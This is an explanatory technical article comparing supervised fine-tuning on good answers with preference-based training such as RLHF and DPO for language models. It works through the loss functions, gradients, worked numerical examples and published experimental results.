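# Learning from contrasts versus positive examples in fine-tuning language models

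## Two ways to fine-tune a language model on examples

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers use it to turn a program that continues documents into one that answers questions and follows instructions. They can fine-tune on examples in two broad ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a prompt with a good answer and raises the probability the model assigns to that answer. Preference training takes a prompt with two answers, one of which a judge has marked as better, and trains the model on the difference between them. Most current models go through both, usually SFT first. Researchers disagree about what a model can learn from comparisons that it could not learn from good answers alone.

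Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difference with a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A warm answer acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick practice run and tells the user to pick a point or two for the audience to remember. A blunt answer tells the user to go over the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. If a human reader prefers the warm answer, SFT trains only on that one. With enough such examples, the model becomes more likely to reproduce all the features of these answers, good or bad. Preference training uses both answers and makes the warm one more probable relative to the blunt one, so the features they share, such as the advice to practise, count for less in the update than their differences.

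### A language model as a distribution over answers

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\; \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

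Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Many papers call $\pi_\theta$ a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the full answer as the trajectory.

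Such products shrink quickly as answers get longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum; the log-probability of that answer is about −69. Raising the log-probability by one unit multiplies the probability by $e$, or about 2.7. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, this is an increase of about one percent per token, so a whole answer can become several times more or less likely while the probability of each token barely changes.

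The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt also have to sum to one, so when SFT makes one answer more likely, it takes probability away from others without selecting which ones.

### Imitating good answers

The SFT loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is the average negative log-probability of the target answers in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ with $|\mathcal{D}|$ examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

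Its gradient, the direction in which the loss grows fastest, is a sum over tokens, again averaged over the dataset (the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average):

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Training steps in the opposite direction, which raises the probability of each target token given the target tokens before it. At each position, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. If the target token currently has probability $p$, the loss pushes its score up with strength $1-p$ and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. A target token at probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, and one at 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. SFT therefore pushes hardest where the model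 gives the example's token a low probability, and very little where that probability is already high. The loss does not compare the example with a worse answer.

This is the same loss that developers use in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) treats pretraining and SFT as one maximum-likelihood rule applied to different data. Lambert notes that SFT normally leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict users' questions. He also notes that SFT uses a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than pretraining does. SFT datasets have grown. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT inherited, used on the order of 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other models.

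### Preference pairs and reward models

Writing a good answer is slow, and for some prompts it takes an expert. Choosing the better of two answers is often easier, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives this as one reason the field turned to comparisons. A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. In the classic procedure, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt, and human labellers choose between them. In many later datasets, another language model judges the answers. For Tülu 3, a pool of models answered 271,000 prompts and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about 10,000 dollars according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025).

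A preference pair records which of two answers is better but not how good either one is, so a pair of excellent answers gets the same kind of label as a pair of poor ones.

To get from orders to numbers, researchers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

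$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of one gives 73 percent, and a gap of three gives 95 percent. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so comparisons between answers to a prompt can reveal how far apart the answers are, but not how good they are in absolute terms. The Bradley-Terry model is a simplification because it uses one number per answer to explain every choice a judge makes. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

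A reward model learns these scores. Developers usually take the model from the SFT stage, add a small output layer that returns a single number, and train it to make the observed choices probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

Once trained, it can score answers that no human has ever read. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The full objective has a second term:

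$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from it, and is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers that the trained model writes. Swapping the two distributions gives a different value, which matters for comparing SFT with RLHF. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose log-probability has risen by ten units needs one extra point of reward to offset the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those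 it was trained on, and because without a restraint the language model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The learning step in RLHF is closer to SFT than it may seem. For an answer $y$ that the model has just written, the update follows

$$A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

which is the SFT direction for that answer, multiplied by a number. If that number were simply a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for an incorrect one, the model would be doing SFT on its own correct answers, and the incorrect ones would contribute nothing. In practice most algorithms subtract a baseline, for instance the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, and the result $A$ goes by the name of advantage. Suppose that four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, the advantages are +0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, and the update pushes two answers up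 and two down.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) stress this point in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, because people tend to think of RLHF as only rewarding good answers. Both common algorithms behave this way: PPO, long the standard choice for RLHF, and the newer GRPO, which compares answers within a group. A fixed baseline reduces the noise in the updates and changes how each update is divided among the answers in a batch. It does not change the average update over all the answers the model might write, since their probabilities sum to one.

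### From the reward model to DPO

RLHF is cumbersome because it keeps several large models in memory and generates new text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023. A short derivation turns RLHF's objective into a loss that depends only on the preference pairs, the model and the reference model.

Take any reward function $r$ and ask which distribution over answers maximizes the RLHF objective. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ and rearranging turns it into a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the solution is

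$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the best model keeps the reference model's distribution and multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that scores 0.3 higher than another gains on it by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20.

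This formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But one can solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model, which contains only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is the probability of a human choice, written entirely in terms of a language model and its reference. Replacing the ideal model $\pi_r$ by the one in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fitting it to the observed choices gives the DPO loss:

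$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with the quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ in place of the score. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a shift that is the same for all answers to a prompt and so does not affect comparisons. The equivalence with RLHF depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the two methods may produce very different models when human choices do not follow it.

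The gradient shows what DPO does to the two answers:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\Big)\Big]$$

The large brackets contain the SFT direction for the preferred answer minus the SFT direction for the rejected one. In this sense, DPO is SFT on the preferred answer and SFT in reverse on the rejected one, with both scaled by the weight in front. The weight lies between zero and one. It is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the model learns to rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

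A long answer has a lower log-probability than a short one because it has more tokens, and an unusual phrase has a lower one than a stock phrase. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability to remove these initial differences, so the loss measures how much each answer's log-probability has changed since training began. In the gradient, the reference model affects only the weight on each pair. It therefore changes the size of a pair's update, while the direction depends on the current model alone. The reference is normally the model from the SFT stage. If the pairs came from a different model that is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred answers and use the result as the reference, which brings it closer to the source of the data.

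DPO has no separate penalty term, but the coefficient $\beta$ still controls how far the model may stray. When $\beta$ is small, the two log-probabilities have to move far apart before the weight fades. For example, the model's implied preference reaches 95 percent when the margin inside $\sigma$ is three. This requires a gap of 30 units between the two log-probability changes at $\beta = 0.1$, but only 6 at $\beta = 0.5$.

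### One DPO step in numbers

In the nervous speaker example, suppose that training with $\beta = 0.1$ has raised the log-probability of the warm answer by 2 relative to the reference model, making it about 7.4 times as probable. The blunt answer's log-probability is 1 lower, making it about 0.37 times as probable. The margin inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.55. The factor in front of the gradient, $\beta$ times the weight, is $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.3)$, or about 0.043. The next step moves the parameters by 0.043 times the learning rate in the direction that makes the warm answer more probable, and by the same multiple in the direction that makes the blunt answer less probable.

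| Change in log-probability, preferred | Change in log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss | $\beta$ × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.050 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.043 |
| −5 | −8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.043 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.057 |

The factor is 0.050 at the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical. Even if the warm answer becomes seven times as probable, the force on the pair drops by only about a seventh.

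In the row with −5 and −8, the warm answer, which people preferred, has become roughly 150 times less probable than it was, and the blunt one roughly 3,000 times less. Yet the margin, the loss and the factor are exactly the same as with +2 and −1, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. The SFT loss on the warm answer, by contrast, would be 7 units higher at −5 than at +2. The missing probability has gone to other answers, which are not in the pair and may be better or worse than both. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that both log-probabilities can fall as DPO proceeds, an effect that researchers call likelihood displacement.

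### Whose answers, and which way they move

The methods also differ in where the training answers come from. Zhao and colleagues define on-policy learning as training on answers sampled from the current model, and off-policy learning as training on answers from any other source, such as human writers, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model. SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy, and RLHF is on-policy.

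Lambert observes that many authors in the preference literature also call data on-policy if it came from the checkpoint at which preference training began. By that looser standard, a fixed set of pairs that the SFT model wrote is on-policy, although strictly it stops being so after the first update. The related terms offline and online usually describe whether the dataset is fixed in advance or grows during training.

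The other distinction is whether a method deliberately lowers the probability of some answers. Tajwar and colleagues use the term negative gradient for a training step that multiplies the gradient of an answer's likelihood by a negative coefficient. DPO does this to every rejected answer, and RLHF does it to every sampled answer with a negative advantage. SFT has no negative gradient, because other answers lose probability only as the target gains it. The positive and negative parts of these updates add together, so researchers can study them separately, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) does for DPO, PPO and GRPO.

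Rejection-sampling fine-tuning helps separate the two distinctions. The model generates many answers to each prompt, commonly 10 to 30 or more, a reward model selects the best, and ordinary SFT then trains the model on those. The method uses comparisons to select answers, but the rejected answers don't contribute to the gradient, so the model never learns directly what to avoid.

| Method | What the model trains on | Samples from the model being trained? | Pushes answers down? |
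|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Supplied good answers | No | No |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Its own best-scoring answers | Yes, in batches | No |
| DPO | A fixed set of preference pairs | No | Yes, the rejected answers |
| RLHF | Its own answers, with scores | Yes, throughout | Yes, answers that score below the baseline |

The table describes the standard form of each method, but variants exist. Online versions of DPO, for example, generate new pairs from the current model during training.

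In an early comparison from the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model of about six billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with human-written ones. The DPO model won about 61 percent of the time and a PPO model 57 percent. SFT on the preferred answers alone gave no significant improvement over the starting model. On that task, the pairs contained useful information that the model did not learn by imitating only the preferred answers. The experiment does not show whether much better preferred answers, or fresh answers from the model itself, would have closed the gap.

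Later work offers three views of what drives improvement. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the preferred answers matters much more than that of the rejected ones, and that a strong contrast helps mainly because it tends to come with better preferred answers. Geng and colleagues argue that the quality gap between the answers can be enough by itself, so a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one, even where SFT on the same weak answers makes it worse. The third view emphasizes whether the answers come from the model being trained. Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling and negative gradients both tend to beat SFT on fixed data, especially when the model rarely gives the best answers. Lambert describes a more radical result from Shenfeld and colleagues, who attributed the whole difference between reinforcement learning and SFT in their experiments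 to on-policy data and found no discernible effect of negative gradients.

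## The case for training only on good answers

The oldest of the three views is that good answers matter most. A pair of mediocre answers shows which is less bad, but only a demonstration gives the model an excellent answer to imitate. SFT also needs no judge, reference model or second answer, and every step raises the probability of a text that somebody chose as worth imitating. DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair while its loss improves. The preferred answers in those pairs may also be better than the answers in the earlier SFT data, so when a model improves under DPO, most of the improvement may come from the preferred answers and very little from the comparison.

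### LIMA and its thousand examples

The best-known early evidence comes from *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with answers. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but answers in one consistent style. From Stack Exchange, for instance, they kept only top answers with a score of at least 10, and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person.

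Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, and the raters preferred GPT-4's answer in the remaining 57 percent of its comparisons. The three models also differ from LIMA in much more than their fine-tuning. Alpaca 65B is a closer comparison because it started from the same LLaMA model. The raters tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca, even though Alpaca had learned from 52,000 examples.

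Zhou and colleagues explained this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough. In a smaller experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples without more varied prompts did little to raise the score.

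Later evidence has weakened the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a Llama-3 8B model fine-tuned on LIMA's data with ones fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from a single task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The task-specific examples gave far better results on those tasks, so they affected more than general chat style. This does little to weaken the case for good answers, since all of these models learned from demonstrations alone, but it suggests that the demonstrations have to fit the task. Coverage also mattered for safety. LIMA's data contained only 13 harmful or malicious prompts, and the model responded safely to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

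### Good answers from the model itself

With rejection-sampling fine-tuning, people don't need to write the answers, because SFT trains the model on the best of its own. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, notes that the resulting dataset is of higher quality than the model's average answer. If a judge ranks 32 random answers from the model, the best is on average at about the 97th percentile of the model's answers.

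Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. OpenAI used it for WebGPT, a model that answered questions with the help of a browser, and Meta used it for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained with rejection sampling alone until the fourth version of its RLHF model, and only after that ran PPO on top. It sampled answers only from the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller ones on them, so the smaller models were simply imitating a stronger one.

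Developers usually repeat the cycle. In the version that *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes, they collect 2,048 answers in each round, each the best of 32 samples, fine-tune the current model on them, and then sample again from the updated model. This used the samples much more efficiently than drawing them all from the starting model.

The method depends on the model producing a good answer. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 32 samples will contain a correct solution 28 percent of the time. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, they will contain one only 0.3 percent of the time. When every sample is wrong, selecting among them doesn't help, but a human demonstration could.

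### Can DPO teach an answer that is not in the data?

Pan and colleagues argue that DPO is subject to a similar limit. Take a prompt $x$ and an answer $y_h$ that deserves a high reward. Let $\mathcal{D}_u$ be the distribution that supplies the prompts and pairs of answers before a judge labels them. Their coverage theorem states that a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves the probability of $y_h$ unchanged if $y_h$ can never occur in a pair:

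$$\pi_{\theta_{t+1}}(y_h \mid x) = \pi_{\theta_t}(y_h \mid x) \quad \text{if } y_h \notin \mathrm{supp}(\mathcal{D}_u)$$

If $y_h$ occurs, its probability rises when the judge prefers it to the alternatives more often than the current model implies, and falls when the judge prefers it less often than that.

The proof treats the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of each answer as a separate quantity that training can adjust by itself, as if the model were a table with one entry per answer. It also neglects terms in the square of the learning rate. A neural network has no such table. All answers depend on the same parameters, so a step on one pair changes the log-probability of $y_h$ by approximately

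$$\eta\,\beta\,w\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x) \cdot \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $w$ is DPO's weight on the pair and the dot is the inner product of two gradients. The theorem needs this product to be zero. For two answers that share words, structure or tone, it generally isn't. If a change to the parameters makes one warm reply to a nervous speaker more probable, it will usually do the same for a slightly different warm reply that nobody wrote down. Even a table with one raw score per answer would break the strict equality, because the probabilities have to sum to one. When a step takes more from the rejected answer than it gives to the preferred one, the answers outside the pair absorb the rest.

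Taken literally, the theorem is therefore false for real language models. If it were true, fine-tuning would be of little use, because long answers almost never recur word for word and nearly everything a fine-tuned model writes lies outside its training data. A weaker version is still true. The loss contains no term that rewards $y_h$ directly, so if the data contain nothing like $y_h$, any improvement must come from generalization. That limit applies to SFT as well. The theorem also requires only that $y_h$ appear somewhere in the pairs, so it does not by itself favour demonstrations over comparisons.

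### The distribution DPO aims for

Pan and colleagues' second theorem describes where DPO would end up if it minimized its loss perfectly. Write $\pi_w$ for the distribution of preferred answers to a prompt and $\pi_l$ for that of rejected answers. The optimum is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Counting pairs shows why. If the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently from $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, pairs with $a$ preferred to $b$ occur in proportion to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with $b$ preferred to $a$ occur in proportion to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. DPO fits the odds between these two orderings, which equal $\pi_w/\pi_l$ at $a$ divided by $\pi_w/\pi_l$ at $b$.

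The result does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it does assume that the preferred and rejected answers are independent and that the model can represent any distribution. Real pairs don't fully satisfy independence, because a judge picks the preferred answer by comparing it with the other one. Real training also stops well short of the optimum. At the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, an answer twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones would gain by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about a thousand.

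Pan and colleagues conclude from this formula that the preferred answers limit what DPO can achieve. When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and the optimum is $\pi_w$, the distribution that SFT on the preferred answers aims for. They argue that the rejected answers matter less because changing $\pi_l$ where $\pi_w$ is already small barely affects the result. They cite experiments by Khaki and colleagues in which pairing the best of several answers with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

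The formula gives less support for this ceiling at smaller values of $\beta$. Suppose that half of the reference model's answers are good, that the rejected answers have the same mix, and that 60 percent of the preferred answers are good. The optimum is 60 percent good answers for both SFT and DPO at $\beta = 1$, but 98 percent for DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. Training on the contrast can therefore raise the model above the average quality of the preferred answers, provided that they include some good ones and the reference model can already write them.

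### When DPO turns into SFT

The third result concerns a special form of online DPO. The preferred answers are fixed, for example because people wrote them, and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training. Pan and colleagues show that for small $\beta$ this is nearly the same as minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

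on the preferred answers.

To derive it, start from the weight in DPO's gradient, which is close to one half while the margin between the two answers is small. With a constant weight, the rejected part of the gradient is an average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the model's own answers, and this average is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

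Pushing down random samples from the model has no effect on average, because each answer's push is offset by the pushes on all the others. This leaves SFT on the preferred answers. The next term in the approximation adds the KL penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$.

The cancellation requires that the rejected answers be ordinary samples from the current model and independent of the preferred ones. It doesn't occur with a standard DPO dataset, where the rejected answers come from an older or different model, or in RLHF, where the update pushes down only answers that score below the baseline. The straight-line approximation also fails as the margin grows. At a margin of three, it gives a weight of −0.25, while the true weight is about 0.05.

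### Varying one side of the pair

To test these ideas, Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already gone through Tülu 3's SFT stage. They used 4,603 prompts from the Open Assistant 2 dataset and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, each with five answers that a separate reward model had sorted from best to worst. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, on which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent and the score corrects for length. Before DPO, the model won 12.7 percent of these comparisons. On UltraFeedback, the results were:

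| Preferred / rejected | Average reward, preferred | Average reward, rejected | Win rate after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | −0.9 | −8.5 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | −0.9 | −4.9 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | −0.9 | −4.2 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | −0.9 | −3.2 | 33.6 |
| High / worst | −3.2 | −8.5 | 30.9 |
| Medium / worst | −4.2 | −8.5 | 26.7 |
| Low / worst | −4.9 | −8.5 | 25.8 |

When the preferred answers were the best ones, changing the rejected answers moved the win rate by only 2.9 points, although the average reward of the rejected answers varied by more than five points. When the rejected answers were the worst ones, improving the preferred answers by four reward points raised the win rate by 10.7 points. Part of that gain could come from the wider quality gap between preferred and rejected answers. But the best/high pairs have a smaller gap than the low/worst pairs, and their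 win rate was still almost eight points higher. On Open Assistant 2, the differences were smaller but in the same direction.

Next, the researchers held the gap roughly constant and raised the quality of both answers. The win rate rose from 24.3 to 33.0 percent with a large gap, and from 21.3 to 28.4 percent with a small one. They also compared a wide gap with a narrow one four times. In two of these comparisons the preferred answers also differed in quality, but in the other two they were identical. When they were identical, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6 to 33.0 percent, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4 to 29.2 percent. These two results are the paper's cleanest evidence that a wider gap adds little once the preferred answers are good.

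Pan and colleagues also tried training without rejected answers. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT on only the best UltraFeedback answers scored 35.8 percent, close to the 37.6 percent of online DPO with fresh rejected answers, as their third theorem predicts. It also came within a point of ordinary DPO on best/worst pairs. These results strongly support training only on good answers, but results on other benchmarks support it less. Ordinary DPO led SFT by about three points on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and by five on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

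Two other results fit the view less well. Even the low/worst pairs doubled the starting model's win rate, similar to the gains Geng and colleagues found with pairs of weak answers. And when Pan and colleagues mixed in pairs containing the model's own answers for 10 percent of the prompts, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 percent, a bigger gain than in either of the comparisons that isolated the gap. All the experiments also started from the same model and used one reward model to define quality.

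### Does SFT already learn a reward?

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, make a more theoretical case that SFT and DPO are close relatives. DPO treats $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward of an answer. Any fine-tuned model defines such a quantity, and SFT raises it on the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues derive SFT from this idea. They start from a model that should match an expert's behaviour without straying far from the reference:

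$$\min_\pi\; D_f(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_E) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu_E$ and $\mu_\pi$ describe which tokens the expert and the model choose in which contexts, and $D_f$ is any of a family of measures of the difference between distributions. A standard duality argument turns this problem into a search for a reward function, with the model always optimal for the current reward. Finding the optimal model for a given reward is the RLHF objective, so DPO's formula for its solution applies, and a log-ratio of probabilities can replace the reward. If $D_f$ is the total variation distance (half the summed absolute differences between the distributions), the result is the SFT objective, which is the average log-probability of the demonstrations, plus terms that Wang and colleagues treat as constants.

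The reference model appears only as a constant in that objective, so it contributes no gradient and nothing holds the trained model near its starting point. Wang and colleagues suggested taking smaller steps to keep it close. For Mistral 7B, they cut the SFT learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate after a later round of DPO rose from 15.6 to 21.5 percent. For Llama-3 8B, a smaller cut raised it from 17.3 to 19.4 percent. Before DPO, the SFT models improved by only a point or less.

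The derivation has a gap. For total variation, the duality holds only for rewards within a fixed range. The first part of the proof keeps to that range, but the last part drops it, and SFT doesn't limit how far a log-probability can rise. The theory also omits rejected answers, which matters more for the comparison with DPO. It assumes that the expert's behaviour is optimal, so a flaw in a demonstration earns as much reward as its strengths. DPO and SFT can share a formula for the reward and still learn different rewards, because a preference pair contains information about what to avoid.

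In one of their own experiments, Wang and colleagues split their SFT and DPO data into four parts each and alternated between the two methods. After the third DPO stage, the model won 13.3 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, but after the next SFT stage it won only 5.1 percent. The two methods used different datasets, so the drop may be due to the training answers as much as the loss functions.

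### Getting more out of good answers

Even if the good answers matter most, SFT may use them badly. It makes the largest updates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Some of these tokens carry valuable new information, while others are typos, odd phrasing or one of many equally good ways to continue. Since 2025, researchers have tried to improve SFT by changing how much each token counts.

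Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed the simplest version, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). They rewrite the SFT gradient as a reinforcement learning update in which an answer earns a reward of one if it matches the demonstration exactly, multiplied by $1/\pi_\theta$. They blame this factor for SFT's poor generalization and cancel it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's own probability:

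$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\, \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the probability as a fixed number. DFT shrinks the push on a target token with probability $p$ from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$ the push hardly changes, from 0.1 to 0.09, but at $p = 0.01$ it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. DFT therefore has almost no effect on the tokens that SFT pushes hardest. The explanation based on $1/\pi_\theta$ is less convincing than the method, since this factor appears only when we rewrite SFT's gradient as if SFT sampled from the model, which it never does.

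Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.0 percent with SFT and to 31.6 percent with DFT. In a second experiment, the model wrote its own solutions and an automatic checker marked them. SFT on the correct solutions gave 24.0 percent, and DPO, which also used the wrong ones, gave 23.2 percent. DFT on the correct solutions reached 35.4 percent, compared with 32.0 percent for GRPO, a full reinforcement learning method. In this setting, DPO gained nothing from the wrong solutions, although the comparison covers one small model and DPO ran at a much lower learning rate.

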